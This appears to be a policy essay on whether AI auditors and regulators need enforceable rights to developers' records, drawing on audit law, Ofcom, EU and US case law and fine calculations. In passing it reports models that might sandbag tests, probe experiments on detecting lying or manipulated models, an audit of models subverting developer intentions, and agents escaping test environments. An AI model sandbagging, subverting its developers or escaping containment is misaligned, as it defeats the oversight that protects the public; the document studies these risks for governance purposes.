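The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that an auditor who cannot obtain all the necessary information must say so in the audit report. An auditor who knowingly or recklessly leaves this statement out commits an offence, so auditors cannot lawfully please a client by concealing its refusal to provide information.

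Accountants call the missing evidence a limitation of scope. Auditing standards require the auditor first to look for the evidence elsewhere, for example by asking the company's customers to confirm what they owe. If the remaining gap could hide a significant error in one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the possible effects of the missing evidence. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor declines to give any opinion.

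An AI auditor could do the same. If a developer withheld the logs of one cluster, the auditor might approve the developer's compute figures except for that cluster's share. If the developer withheld all its incident logs, the auditor should give no opinion on how well the developer handles incidents.

An auditor can issue such a report within weeks, without going to court. It puts pressure on companies because banks and investors expect a clean report on the accounts and may refuse to lend or invest without one. AI audits do not yet have readers who respond in this way. A law could change that by requiring a regulator to follow up every limited report, or by barring public bodies from buying a model whose developer had received one.

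### Adapting these rights to AI

4chan could ignore Ofcom because it had no staff, property or operations in Britain. The leading AI developers are more exposed to British enforcement. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and sell to British customers. An AI regulator would have less influence over a foreign developer that only published its model's weights for anyone to download.

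In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop serving a site or to block it. These orders make sense if the aim is to protect British users from harmful content, which a site can also largely achieve by blocking British users itself. They would be less useful to an AI regulator, because a model that nobody in Britain can use may still help someone abroad attack British computers, and the regulator would still not have the records.

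Under the Companies Act, a British parent company must take all reasonable steps to obtain information that its auditor wants from a foreign subsidiary. But most frontier developers have an American parent, which a British subsidiary cannot command. In its notice to 4chan, Ofcom told the company to ask other members of its corporate group for any missing information, or explain why it could not get it. An AI law could go further and make the company that supplies a model in Britain liable if the rest of the group refuses to provide the information.

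Letting auditors demand whatever they think necessary is less risky in finance, because auditors there share standards for what evidence they need, and others can use those standards to judge whether they asked for too much. AI auditors have no settled standards. Two competent firms could disagree about which tests would show that a safeguard works, and so about whether a refusal to provide information had left a serious gap. Compute records are the easiest place to start, because checking them against a data centre's logs is much like reconciling a ledger with bank statements.

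The right to see everything at all times would also be dangerous if an auditor's copies included model weights or instructions for making a weapon. Leaked accounts can embarrass a company or move its share price, but this material, if leaked, could help someone kill people, and punishing the culprit would not retrieve it. Ofcom's power to watch systems remotely may be a better precedent for such items than its power to demand documents. An AI auditor could watch the developer run a dangerous test and record the result without taking copies of the weights or the model's answers.

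## Whether enforceable rights are needed

The British laws show that a legislature can give regulators and private auditors strong rights to information, but not that AI regulators and auditors need such rights. Some people who want more outside scrutiny of AI developers think contracts and published reports can provide it. Others accept that the law should force developers to open their records, but might let only the government read them.

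### The case for a binding right

The public chatbot that outsiders can test may not be a developer's most dangerous product. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use some systems only internally, or supply versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. Developers also withhold some details of how models might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, because publishing them could make misuse easier. Future models might deliberately perform badly in tests. Published information is therefore likely to become a poorer guide to the risks as models improve.

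A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, but it also decides whether the model is safe enough to release while competing to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure safety teams to check less or approve a model early. The developer can also refuse outside review. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute in September, Semafor reported fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier models.

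Voluntary audits may also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because these developers bear costs that their rivals avoid. Requiring every large developer to be audited would remove this disadvantage, which may be the best argument for mandatory audits that a developer could make.

The employees who wrote the open letter of June 2024 also assumed that companies would not volunteer enough information. The AI researchers Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it too, according to Computer Weekly. But the letter was largely about employees' freedom to raise concerns, so it supports the claim that voluntary disclosure is inadequate more than it supports any particular power for regulators. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further by calling for government examiners and penalties, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported compulsory quarterly reports.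 An article in Tech Policy Press argues that enforcement will be weak if only the companies' own employees can audit their AI systems.

The position of Brundage and colleagues is less clear. They want auditors to have deep access and governments to set minimum standards and punish negligent audits. Yet their eight recommendations rely on measures such as accreditation, insurance and government purchasing rules, and none creates a general legal right to a developer's records.

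### The case for disclosure and contracts

The Cato Institute, which prefers the White House accord to government licensing, is the clearest supporter of leaving access to contracts. One good argument for this position is that nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's hacking and weapons-related abilities. It also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there is still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. The paper makes these points to criticise vague legislation, not to defend contracts. Still, a developer and an evaluator can rewrite a contract for the next model, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad definition.

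Pressure from customers might also make compulsion unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will pay for certification if people avoid products without it. They think audits could help AI developers win government contracts and get insurance. But this works best when the customer bears the risk. Someone who distrusts one brand of milk can buy another, whereas Hugging Face could not have prevented July's break-in by choosing a different AI supplier.

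Evaluators have directed some of their demands at companies rather than legislators. The AI Evaluator Forum asks every frontier developer to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers, including Hinton, had signed the request by October. Hinton had also signed the employees' letter, and the two positions are compatible because a person can want better contracts now and a law later.

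### The case for confining compulsion to government

Nobody prominent seems to argue in full that only governments should have compulsory access, though several people and proposals come close. The strongest argument for this position is that giving private evaluators access makes leaks more likely. Each additional firm that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves, and an evaluator's staff may later work for a rival. Officials can hold security clearances and can go to prison for disclosing what they learn.

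AI companies share the worry about rivals, but have responded by negotiating restrictions on private evaluators rather than asking for government inspectors. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives only the energy secretary a right to information, and it does not cite leaks as the reason. Representative Lori Trahan told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). Her reason is accountability, and the draft bill she published with Jay Obernolte relies on private auditors.

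Giving only the government access would not remove the risk of theft, because an agency with every developer's secrets would be an attractive target. The public would also learn only what officials chose to release. Gizmodo has reported a fight inside the White House over how much of the government's model reviews the public should see.

A narrower right of access is easier to defend. The law could reserve model weights and detailed weapons tests for officials, and let private auditors see compute records, incident logs and records of decisions. Brundage and colleagues expect that the most demanding audits will need government involvement, partly because they require national security information.

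### What the companies support

OpenAI has called for binding rules. Its 2026 proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. A press report reposted on longform.social quotes the full proposal as requiring the most capable models to "undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release". CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the proposal also includes annual independent audits of large developers. OpenAI later said that the country needed "more than voluntary commitments", and it has named independent audits as one of the core elements that state laws should share.

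Accepting mandatory tests is consistent with opposing a government veto, since a regulator can have a right to information without the power to stop a product. How much CAISI could see matters more. It could learn a good deal if it chose which version to test and could read the training records, but much less if the developer supplied a finished product and a summary. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the blueprint for postponing such choices. For example, the blueprint attaches several duties to "severe risk" without defining it, and would have CAISI develop the missing evaluation methods with the companies it would evaluate.

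OpenAI may also have commercial reasons for its position. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. The article also says that OpenAI probably has genuine safety concerns. Anthropic called the executive order, which makes review voluntary, an important step.

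Contract negotiations show more clearly what the companies will accept. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as of 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and the company said the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions.

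OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, is a reasonable compromise for a first project, but nothing obliges OpenAI to offer the same terms again. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

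### What auditors need to see

An auditor needs fairly little access if they trust the developer, but a great deal if they have to rule out deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* divides audits into four levels on this basis, and each level includes the access of the levels before it.

| Level of assurance | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the audit can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
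| Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; compute allocation records; past incidents; wider staff interviews | Careless practices; test results chosen because they look good |
| High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; detailed compute accounting; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
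| Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought that if serious investment began soon, high assurance might become possible in early 2027 and very high assurance late in 2027. They stressed that both dates were uncertain.

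Compute accounting is on their list because it can reveal models that an auditor would otherwise miss. A developer may have a well-protected public product and a riskier model that only its staff use. An auditor who examined only the product would truthfully report that it was safe, and readers might wrongly conclude that the whole company was. A gap in the compute records may also show that the company has lost track of its own activities, which is a problem even if it is hiding nothing. At the two lower levels, however, auditors largely have to take the company's compute figures on trust, because checking them properly is technically difficult.

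Ordinary contracts are poorly suited to high assurance. At this level, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor, and would let the auditor examine any area of concern for several years. A developer could agree to such terms and fund the audit through an independent body, but few companies would volunteer for an investigation they could not narrow or end. Contracts can probably deliver limited and moderate assurance, but a binding right looks much more necessary if the public needs to know that a developer has no large undeclared model.

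### Experiments on access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and greater size. Their auditors were small neural networks, which they called probes. They ran each combination of the three resources 64 times to see how much chance affected the results.

In the fairness task, the probes estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups on average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers that each took five numbers and gave a yes-or-no answer. The probes made between 4 and 100 queries per estimate and had between 500 and 200,000 adjustable parameters. At the lowest level of access, they received only the classifier's answers. Higher levels added the raw score behind each answer and, one at a time, the classifier's three hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations.

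More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, on a scale where the gap between the groups can range from 0 to 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, so an auditor who can collect enough answers has little reason to inspect the classifier's internals.

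Internal access mattered far more for detecting manipulation. In this task, which used 1,500 classifiers, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to make the false answer look plausible. They measured success on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Probes that saw only the answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the hidden layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Probes with full access therefore averaged only about 0.69, although the best combinations did better. Extra queries didn't help much beyond about 100 per model.

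In the third task, probes trained on 100 to 3,000 examples classified whether replies from four real language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. Access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe trained on 3,000 examples without access to hidden layers scored 0.90. With access to one layer, a probe scored 0.92 after training on only 100 examples and 0.98 after training on 3,000.

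These scores fell sharply when the models lied in ways that were not in the probes' training data. With full access and all the examples, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie the scores for two of the models fell to about chance. More training examples sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

The experiments show that a single rule on access would work badly for some audits. A developer protecting its model's internals might reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but that offer would be useless to an auditor who suspects the developer of faking its answers. Access requirements may also need to vary by model, because probes that use only the replies scored 0.78 on one language model and 0.91 on another.

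The probes were tested under much easier conditions than an auditor of a frontier developer would face. A classifier with five inputs is a very simple stand-in for a frontier model, and the language models lied mostly because someone had instructed or pressured them to. The researchers also knew which answers were false and could train their probes on thousands of labelled examples. A real auditor rarely has such examples and would not know what kind of deception to look for. The best result in each set of 64 runs may be partly luck, although Goyal and colleagues note that better probe designs could also achieve more with the same access.

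The experiments also did not test compute records, incident logs or interviews. An information right would most often cover these items, and auditors use them differently. For example, an auditor could not learn by querying a public model, however many times, that OpenAI's staff had noticed agents on an unauthorised message board in May.

### Theft of models and secrets

Developers have good reason to worry about theft. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and they suspect there are more. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that giving technical information to auditors who work inside the company improves an audit but increases the security risk.

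On-site review and secure rooms reduce the risk, because the auditor takes away only notes or results. Staged access also helps. An auditor might start with less sensitive material, such as policies and incident reports, then sample the logs, and ask for the model's internals only if a question remains. The lie detection results suggest that even then a single layer may sometimes be enough. Gomez and colleagues also list limits on how long and how fast an auditor can read data. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the connection carries one gigabyte a day, copying them would take more than two and a half years.

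Newer methods could let each side keep its secrets from the other. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that runs an evaluation inside a protected part of a chip, but so far only on small systems that no customers use. OpenAI has taken a more conventional approach, treating security as a condition of outside testing rather than a reason to avoid it. Before releasing Astra, it said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations.

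None of this fully resolves disputes about what an auditor may publish. A person with knowledge of such disputes told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can also show how risky a model is. Giving the regulator a detailed report and publishing a shorter one would help, provided the developer does not control both.

### Cost and delay

The direct cost of an audit is modest for the companies required to have one. The Illinois law and the draft federal bill both require audits only of developers with revenue above $500 million. At that threshold, an audit costing $1 million would take 0.2% of revenue, and one costing $5 million a year would take 1%.

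Time may be a greater problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a six-month audit could end after the developer has replaced the model. A law requiring a complete audit before every release would slow developers considerably, which some advocates might want.

However, a right to information need not delay a model's release, because the developer can release the model while the auditor reads the records. Brundage and colleagues propose a review once or twice a year of matters that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, and a shorter review after a serious incident or a major release. Software would monitor whatever changes daily. Gomez and colleagues similarly conclude that, in internal audits, checking how a company makes decisions causes little friction, while testing the models causes the most and produces results that go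 out of date fastest.

### Expertise

An agency that cannot understand the records might ask for the wrong ones or draw the wrong conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say that most governments persistently struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary skills. But they report that CAISI and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI has described working with a CAISI team that combined knowledge of cybersecurity and AI agents to look for new weaknesses in products such as ChatGPT Agent. The project shows that a government can assemble competent specialists, but not how they would fare against a reluctant company, since OpenAI cooperated.

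Private evaluators face scientific limits too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. Regulators and auditors therefore cannot certify that a frontier model is safe, and a law requiring them to do so would create false confidence.

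Many important questions can be answered without this science. A competent investigator with the right logs can establish how many agents left a test environment, when staff first noticed and whether anyone stopped the test. Checking compute records against a data centre's logs takes technical knowledge, but it doesn't require predicting what a model will do next year.

### Political misuse

A government could use an information right to harass a company it disliked or help one it favoured. This concern is realistic in the United States, where Anthropic has clashed with the Pentagon and, Fortune reported, export controls effectively took two of its models off the market in June. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more burdensome than Biden's policies.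 Others besides critics of regulation have also objected. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations signed a letter asking for the release of the review rules, and that Americans for Responsible Innovation was among the groups leading the effort.

These complaints concern a formally voluntary system, so avoiding compulsory powers does not prevent political pressure. A statute could at least give developers rules to invoke. It could name the agency, require the agency to state the purpose of each request, and let a court review the request. It could also forbid the agency from passing the records to officials who buy AI for the armed forces or decide on export controls, except in defined emergencies.

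A determined administration might ignore those limits, especially if the developer depended on government contracts. That is the best argument against giving the government exclusive access, and one reason Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors.

### Candour in internal records

If engineers expect a regulator to read everything they write, they may stop writing down their doubts. An early message that a model "might be dangerous" could look damning later, even if the engineer was only guessing. A company might also move sensitive discussions to meetings without minutes. This objection to enforceable rights is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on evidence from AI companies.

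The risk that people will write less honestly because they fear a regulator varies widely by type of record. Machines produce compute logs and most records of what agents do, so this fear won't make those records less accurate, although a company could decide to keep fewer of them. A duty to retain specified logs would deal with that. The risk is greatest for personal judgements and informal reviews after an incident.

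Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers one form of protection. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Employees can therefore speculate without Apollo publishing their guesses. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. However, OpenAI can still keep an inconvenient account out of the report if no other evidence supports it.

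Employees may fear their employer more than a regulator. Mikita Balesni, one of the three people OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed his account. Brundage and colleagues point out that in aviation, near misses often give early warning of later failures, but only if staff can report them without retaliation. An AI law could protect employees who answer an auditor and, like the British Companies Act, prevent prosecutors from using most of those answers against them.

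### Auditors who depend on the companies

The most serious doubt about private audits is whether the auditors will be independent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Their staff may own shares in a developer or hope for a job there. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron, which it also audited, and overlooked signs of fraud. They add that studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives bias findings in favour of management.

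Philanthropic funding makes evaluators less dependent on developers but raises other questions. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members share funders and personnel with each other and with the industry. It cites Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A previous job does not prove bias, and people who have never worked near a frontier developer may not know what to look for. But if most evaluators come from the same circle, they may overlook the same problems.

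Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds several gaps in the Forum's independence standard for its members' evaluations. By his reading, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the deliberately absurd example of an evaluator who once co-founded the company he is assessing, gave his shares to his sister and receives a lucrative job offer from her during the evaluation. The Forum could close most of these gaps with longer waiting periods and fuller disclosure.

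Evaluators worry about whether a developer will invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". This pressure is a reason to give auditors a legal right to information and also to distrust private audits.

A right to the records doesn't help much if the developer can still choose and dismiss the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie suggest learning from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. An insurer that overlooks a faulty boiler may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to look carefully. AI insurers may be unable to cover the worst disasters, but a regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and use it to pay auditors that the regulator assigns. Developers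 would then no longer be able to reward a lenient auditor, although the law would also need to stop the regulator from rewarding one.

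## Whether refusal should be a violation without proof of harm

A developer that can ignore questions without penalty will frustrate even a well-funded, independent auditor or regulator. The EU's AI Act and the two British laws therefore make failure to answer punishable in itself. None of the three American state laws has an equally clear rule, and Congress has not adopted one. Whether the states and Congress should do so depends largely on how the law would treat a company with an honest reason to refuse.

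### The elements of the violation

A regulator could prove a refusal violation without establishing what the records contain. It would have to show only that it made a valid request, that the deadline passed, and that the company did not answer adequately. The company would not be liable if it had a lawful excuse, for example that the material was legally privileged or that a fire had destroyed it.

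EU competition law requires slightly more of a valid information request than the AI Act does. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Limits on EU Information Requests in Competition Investigations* (2016), an order to supply information must state the penalties for not answering and the company's right to go to court, as well as the legal basis, purpose, contents and deadline. A new AI law should require both additional statements, because a company that has read them would find it hard to claim that it didn't expect the penalty.

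An answer can be adequate without matching the request exactly. Goyal and colleagues call two resources "fungible" if an auditor can trade one for the other without losing accuracy. A developer that offers such a trade has not really refused if the substitute can answer the auditor's question.

Outright refusal is the easiest failure to prove, since the regulator only needs to show that it requested information and received none. Delay is less serious if the answer is still useful when it arrives, but a late reply about a model the company has already replaced may be no more useful than no reply.

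Partial answers are harder to deal with because the regulator has to notice that something is missing, as the outside researchers did with OpenAI's early transcripts of the Hugging Face breach. A law could require the company to list what it left out and explain why. The regulator could then discuss those omissions with the company, and knowingly concealing an omission would count as giving a false answer.

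A company that knowingly gives false answers deserves a higher penalty than one that stays silent, because a regulator may rely on the answers and close a case.

Destroying records after a request arrives is worse still, since no later order can bring them back. But if the company deleted them earlier under its normal retention schedule, it has not refused anything. Only a separate duty to keep records would cover that case.

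### The developer holds the proof

The main argument for making refusal itself a violation is that a regulator needs the evidence the developer is withholding to prove harm. *Rule of Thumb*, a 2026 paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, argues more generally that enforcement of AI rules often falters for lack of evidence, and attributes this lack to weak requirements for transparency and access to models. It notes that authorities overseeing the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, can obtain the training and test data but normally cannot feed the system new data to see how it responds.

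The problem is greatest for models that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot find out independently which of these systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. The regulator may not even be able to show that its law applies. For example, if the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the company will not say how many it used, a regulator that must first prove a breach cannot begin a case.

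Sometimes a victim holds part of the proof of harm, as Hugging Face did in July. But victims know only about the damage on their side, not when the developer's staff first noticed a problem or how many similar escapes did no damage. To prevent the next incident, a regulator needs to know about those near misses, which involve no harm that it could prove.

As a middle course, a legislature could require reasonable suspicion of a breach before a company has to answer. This would prevent some pointless requests, but it would also rule out routine checks, such as asking every large developer to reconcile its compute records once a year. And if a developer has not declared a model, outsiders may have no grounds for suspicion.

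Making refusal a violation does not help a regulator that does not know which developers to ask. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* makes this criticism of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires developers to hand over materials on request but leaves the government to identify those developers. New York's disclosure statements do give the state a list of the companies its law covers, but California has no such list.

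### When silence is cheaper

A simple model shows how large a fine for refusing has to be. Let *F* be the fine for a breach that the records would reveal, *p* the chance that the regulator would find the breach if it had the records, and *R* the fine for withholding them. A company that cares only about fines does better by staying silent if:

R < p × F

If the chance is 50% and the fine for the breach is €600 million, the right-hand side is €300 million. If the fine for refusing is smaller than that, refusing is cheaper than disclosing.

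The regulator might still discover the breach without the records, perhaps from a whistleblower. It might also fail to collect the fine for refusing. If *q* is the chance of discovery despite the refusal, and *r* the chance that the company actually pays for refusing, silence is cheaper if:

r × R < (p − q) × F

If *q* is 10% and *r* is 80%, the fine for refusing must again reach €300 million, because the two corrections happen to cancel out. If the company has only a 50% chance of having to pay, the fine must rise to €480 million. That chance could be much lower for a foreign developer with no assets in the regulator's territory.

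For a developer with nothing to hide, *p* is close to zero, so even a modest fine makes answering sensible unless the answer is expensive to produce or exposes valuable secrets. Large fines are needed mainly for developers that expect the records to hurt them.

This calculation counts only fines. Disclosure could also lead to lawsuits, lost customers or an order to withdraw a product. If these would cost the company another €600 million once the regulator discovered the breach, the first formula would require a fine for refusing of €600 million instead of €300 million. Silence can also damage a company's reputation, and a regulator may be able to ask again. Three successive fines of €120 million would cost more than the €300 million the company saves by staying silent in the first example. A ban on selling the AI model until the company answers could cost more than any of these amounts.

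### The maximum fines compared

The table applies the maximum fines to a company with an annual turnover of 20 billion, treating euros and dollars as equal for simplicity.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 600 million | 3% |
| Illinois, first violation | 1 million | 0.005% |
| Illinois, each later violation | 3 million | 0.015% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), one violation lasting 30 days | 30 million | 0.15% |
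| FRONTIER Act (bill), one violation lasting 300 days | 300 million | 1.5% |

The company earns enough to cover the higher Illinois penalty in about 80 minutes. The deterrent may be even weaker than that suggests, because it is unclear whether the penalty covers refusing an auditor.

The Illinois fines show that punishing refusal as severely as the breach it might hide is not enough. The Illinois General Assembly set the same maximum fine for every failure on its list, so if refusal counts as one, a company saves little in fines by withholding evidence of another violation. But the fines are so small that the company can ignore them and consider only the commercial cost of disclosure.

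The EU's maximum fine is high enough for the first example, but the Commission may find it hard to impose anything near it for a first refusal. The European Commission's text of Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate and to reflect the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission cannot cite the gravity of a breach that nobody has found. It could argue that obstructing oversight of a very capable model is grave in itself, as Ofcom argued about withheld information in the 4chan case.

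Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, in July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaking the bill's reporting and auditing rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee, so it will probably lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

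### Honest disputes and overbroad demands

A developer may sincerely believe that a request goes beyond what the law allows. If the regulator can fine it for refusing on that basis, the developer will hand over records the regulator has no right to see rather than risk the fine. Larger fines increase this pressure, so the deterrence model supports them only if companies also have a safe way to object.

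Broad demands are a problem under existing laws. Just Security, a law and policy site, criticises American administrative subpoenas, which agencies can issue without showing probable cause that anyone broke the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission can demand "any records" relevant to its investigations and regularly seeks private text messages from personal phones. An AI regulator with the same power could ask for everything a safety team had written to friends and journalists, even if it needed only the log of one test.

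European judges have rejected regulators' information requests for being too vague. In 2011 the Commission ordered several cement makers to answer long questionnaires about possible breaches of competition law. One of them, Buzzi Unicem, appealed to the European Court of Justice. Wahl (2015), in *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, advised the Court on the limits of the Commission's powers. The Court annulled the order in 2016 because it found the Commission's reasons "excessively succinct, vague and generic", as Kluwer Competition Law Blog reports. Buzzi Unicem had committed no violation by objecting, but the ruling came about five years after the order.

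### City of Los Angeles v. Patel

American constitutional law limits penalties that apply before a company has had a chance to object. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep records about their guests for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

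A group of motel operators sued in 2003, and the Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. It assumed that the inspections were meant to enforce the record-keeping rules and not simply to investigate crime. Officials can carry out such inspections without a traditional warrant. But under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, a business must have the chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before the business faces a penalty. Without that chance, the Court wrote, officers could use inspections as a pretext for harassment. An operator could refuse only "at his or her own peril", even if the police had searched the hotel ten times a day for three months.

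This requirement is modest. An officer can issue a subpoena on a simple form, without probable cause, and a review happens only if the business objects. An administrative law judge, who works within the executive branch, can conduct the review. If an officer reasonably suspects that someone will tamper with the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing. The Court noted that federal bodies already had about 335 powers to issue administrative subpoenas, so its rule was fairly familiar. The ruling also did not change the duty to keep the records.

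An American AI law could therefore punish refusal without proof of harm or proof that the regulator suspected anything, but it would have to let the developer contest the request first. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill looks vulnerable on this point because it imposes a fine of at least $1 million a day and a ban on release but provides no procedure for hearing objections.

Congress might try to avoid this requirement by treating frontier AI as a dangerous industry. The Court allows looser inspection rules for "closely regulated" businesses, but it has recognised only four kinds: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Little, writing for SCOTUSblog, thinks *Patel* restricts the exception to intrinsically dangerous industries. Frontier AI fits that description better than hotels do. But Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches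 of Hotel Records* (2015) quotes the Court's requirement of a long history of government oversight, which AI does not have. The inspection rules must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. Adding a right to object would be much safer for Congress than relying on the exception.

In *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied *Patel* to a large manufacturer. The attorney general of Texas had demanded records from Spirit AeroSystems, which makes fuselages for Boeing, under a law that required managers to give access to company records "immediately". A company that refused could lose its right to do business in Texas, and its manager could be jailed for up to 180 days. The attorney general said he normally gave companies several weeks, but the court was not persuaded because he could end that practice at any time.

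The Texas law survived anyway, because the state's supreme court had meanwhile interpreted it as allowing review before compliance. Judges might uphold a badly drafted AI law in the same way. But a regulator that relied on this could spend its first year in court defending the validity of its power and obtain no records.

Another ruling lets companies go to court earlier in some cases. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously held in April 2026 that, even before a state subpoena is enforced, federal courts may review whether it chills protected speech. New Jersey had demanded donor lists from a network of pregnancy centres. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the Court rejected the argument that a subpoena harms nobody until a judge orders compliance. A developer might use this ruling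 against a demand for the names of employees who had criticised the government's AI policy, but it would have much more trouble claiming that its chip logs were protected speech.

### Orkem v Commission

The Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covers individuals in the United States but not companies. Companies have limited protection in the EU under *Orkem v Commission*, a competition case. The European Commission suspected plastics producers of fixing prices and ordered one of them, Orkem, to answer a list of questions.

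In 1989 the European Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand documents and facts from Orkem, such as the circumstances of the producers' meetings and who had attended. It could not demand particulars of every "concerted measure" that Orkem had considered or adopted to support prices, because a straightforward answer would have admitted the offence, and the Commission has to prove an infringement itself.

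The European Court of Justice applied the same reasoning in *Case 27/88* (1989), a case involving the chemicals company Solvay that it decided the same day. It found that companies have no general right to withhold evidence against themselves. A later judgment on the legal database Lexploria describes a duty to cooperate actively with an investigation, and companies must produce existing documents even if these help prove a breach. Rulings by the European Court of Human Rights cast some doubt on this narrow approach, but EU judges kept to it in the Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), which concerned an information order backed by daily penalties.

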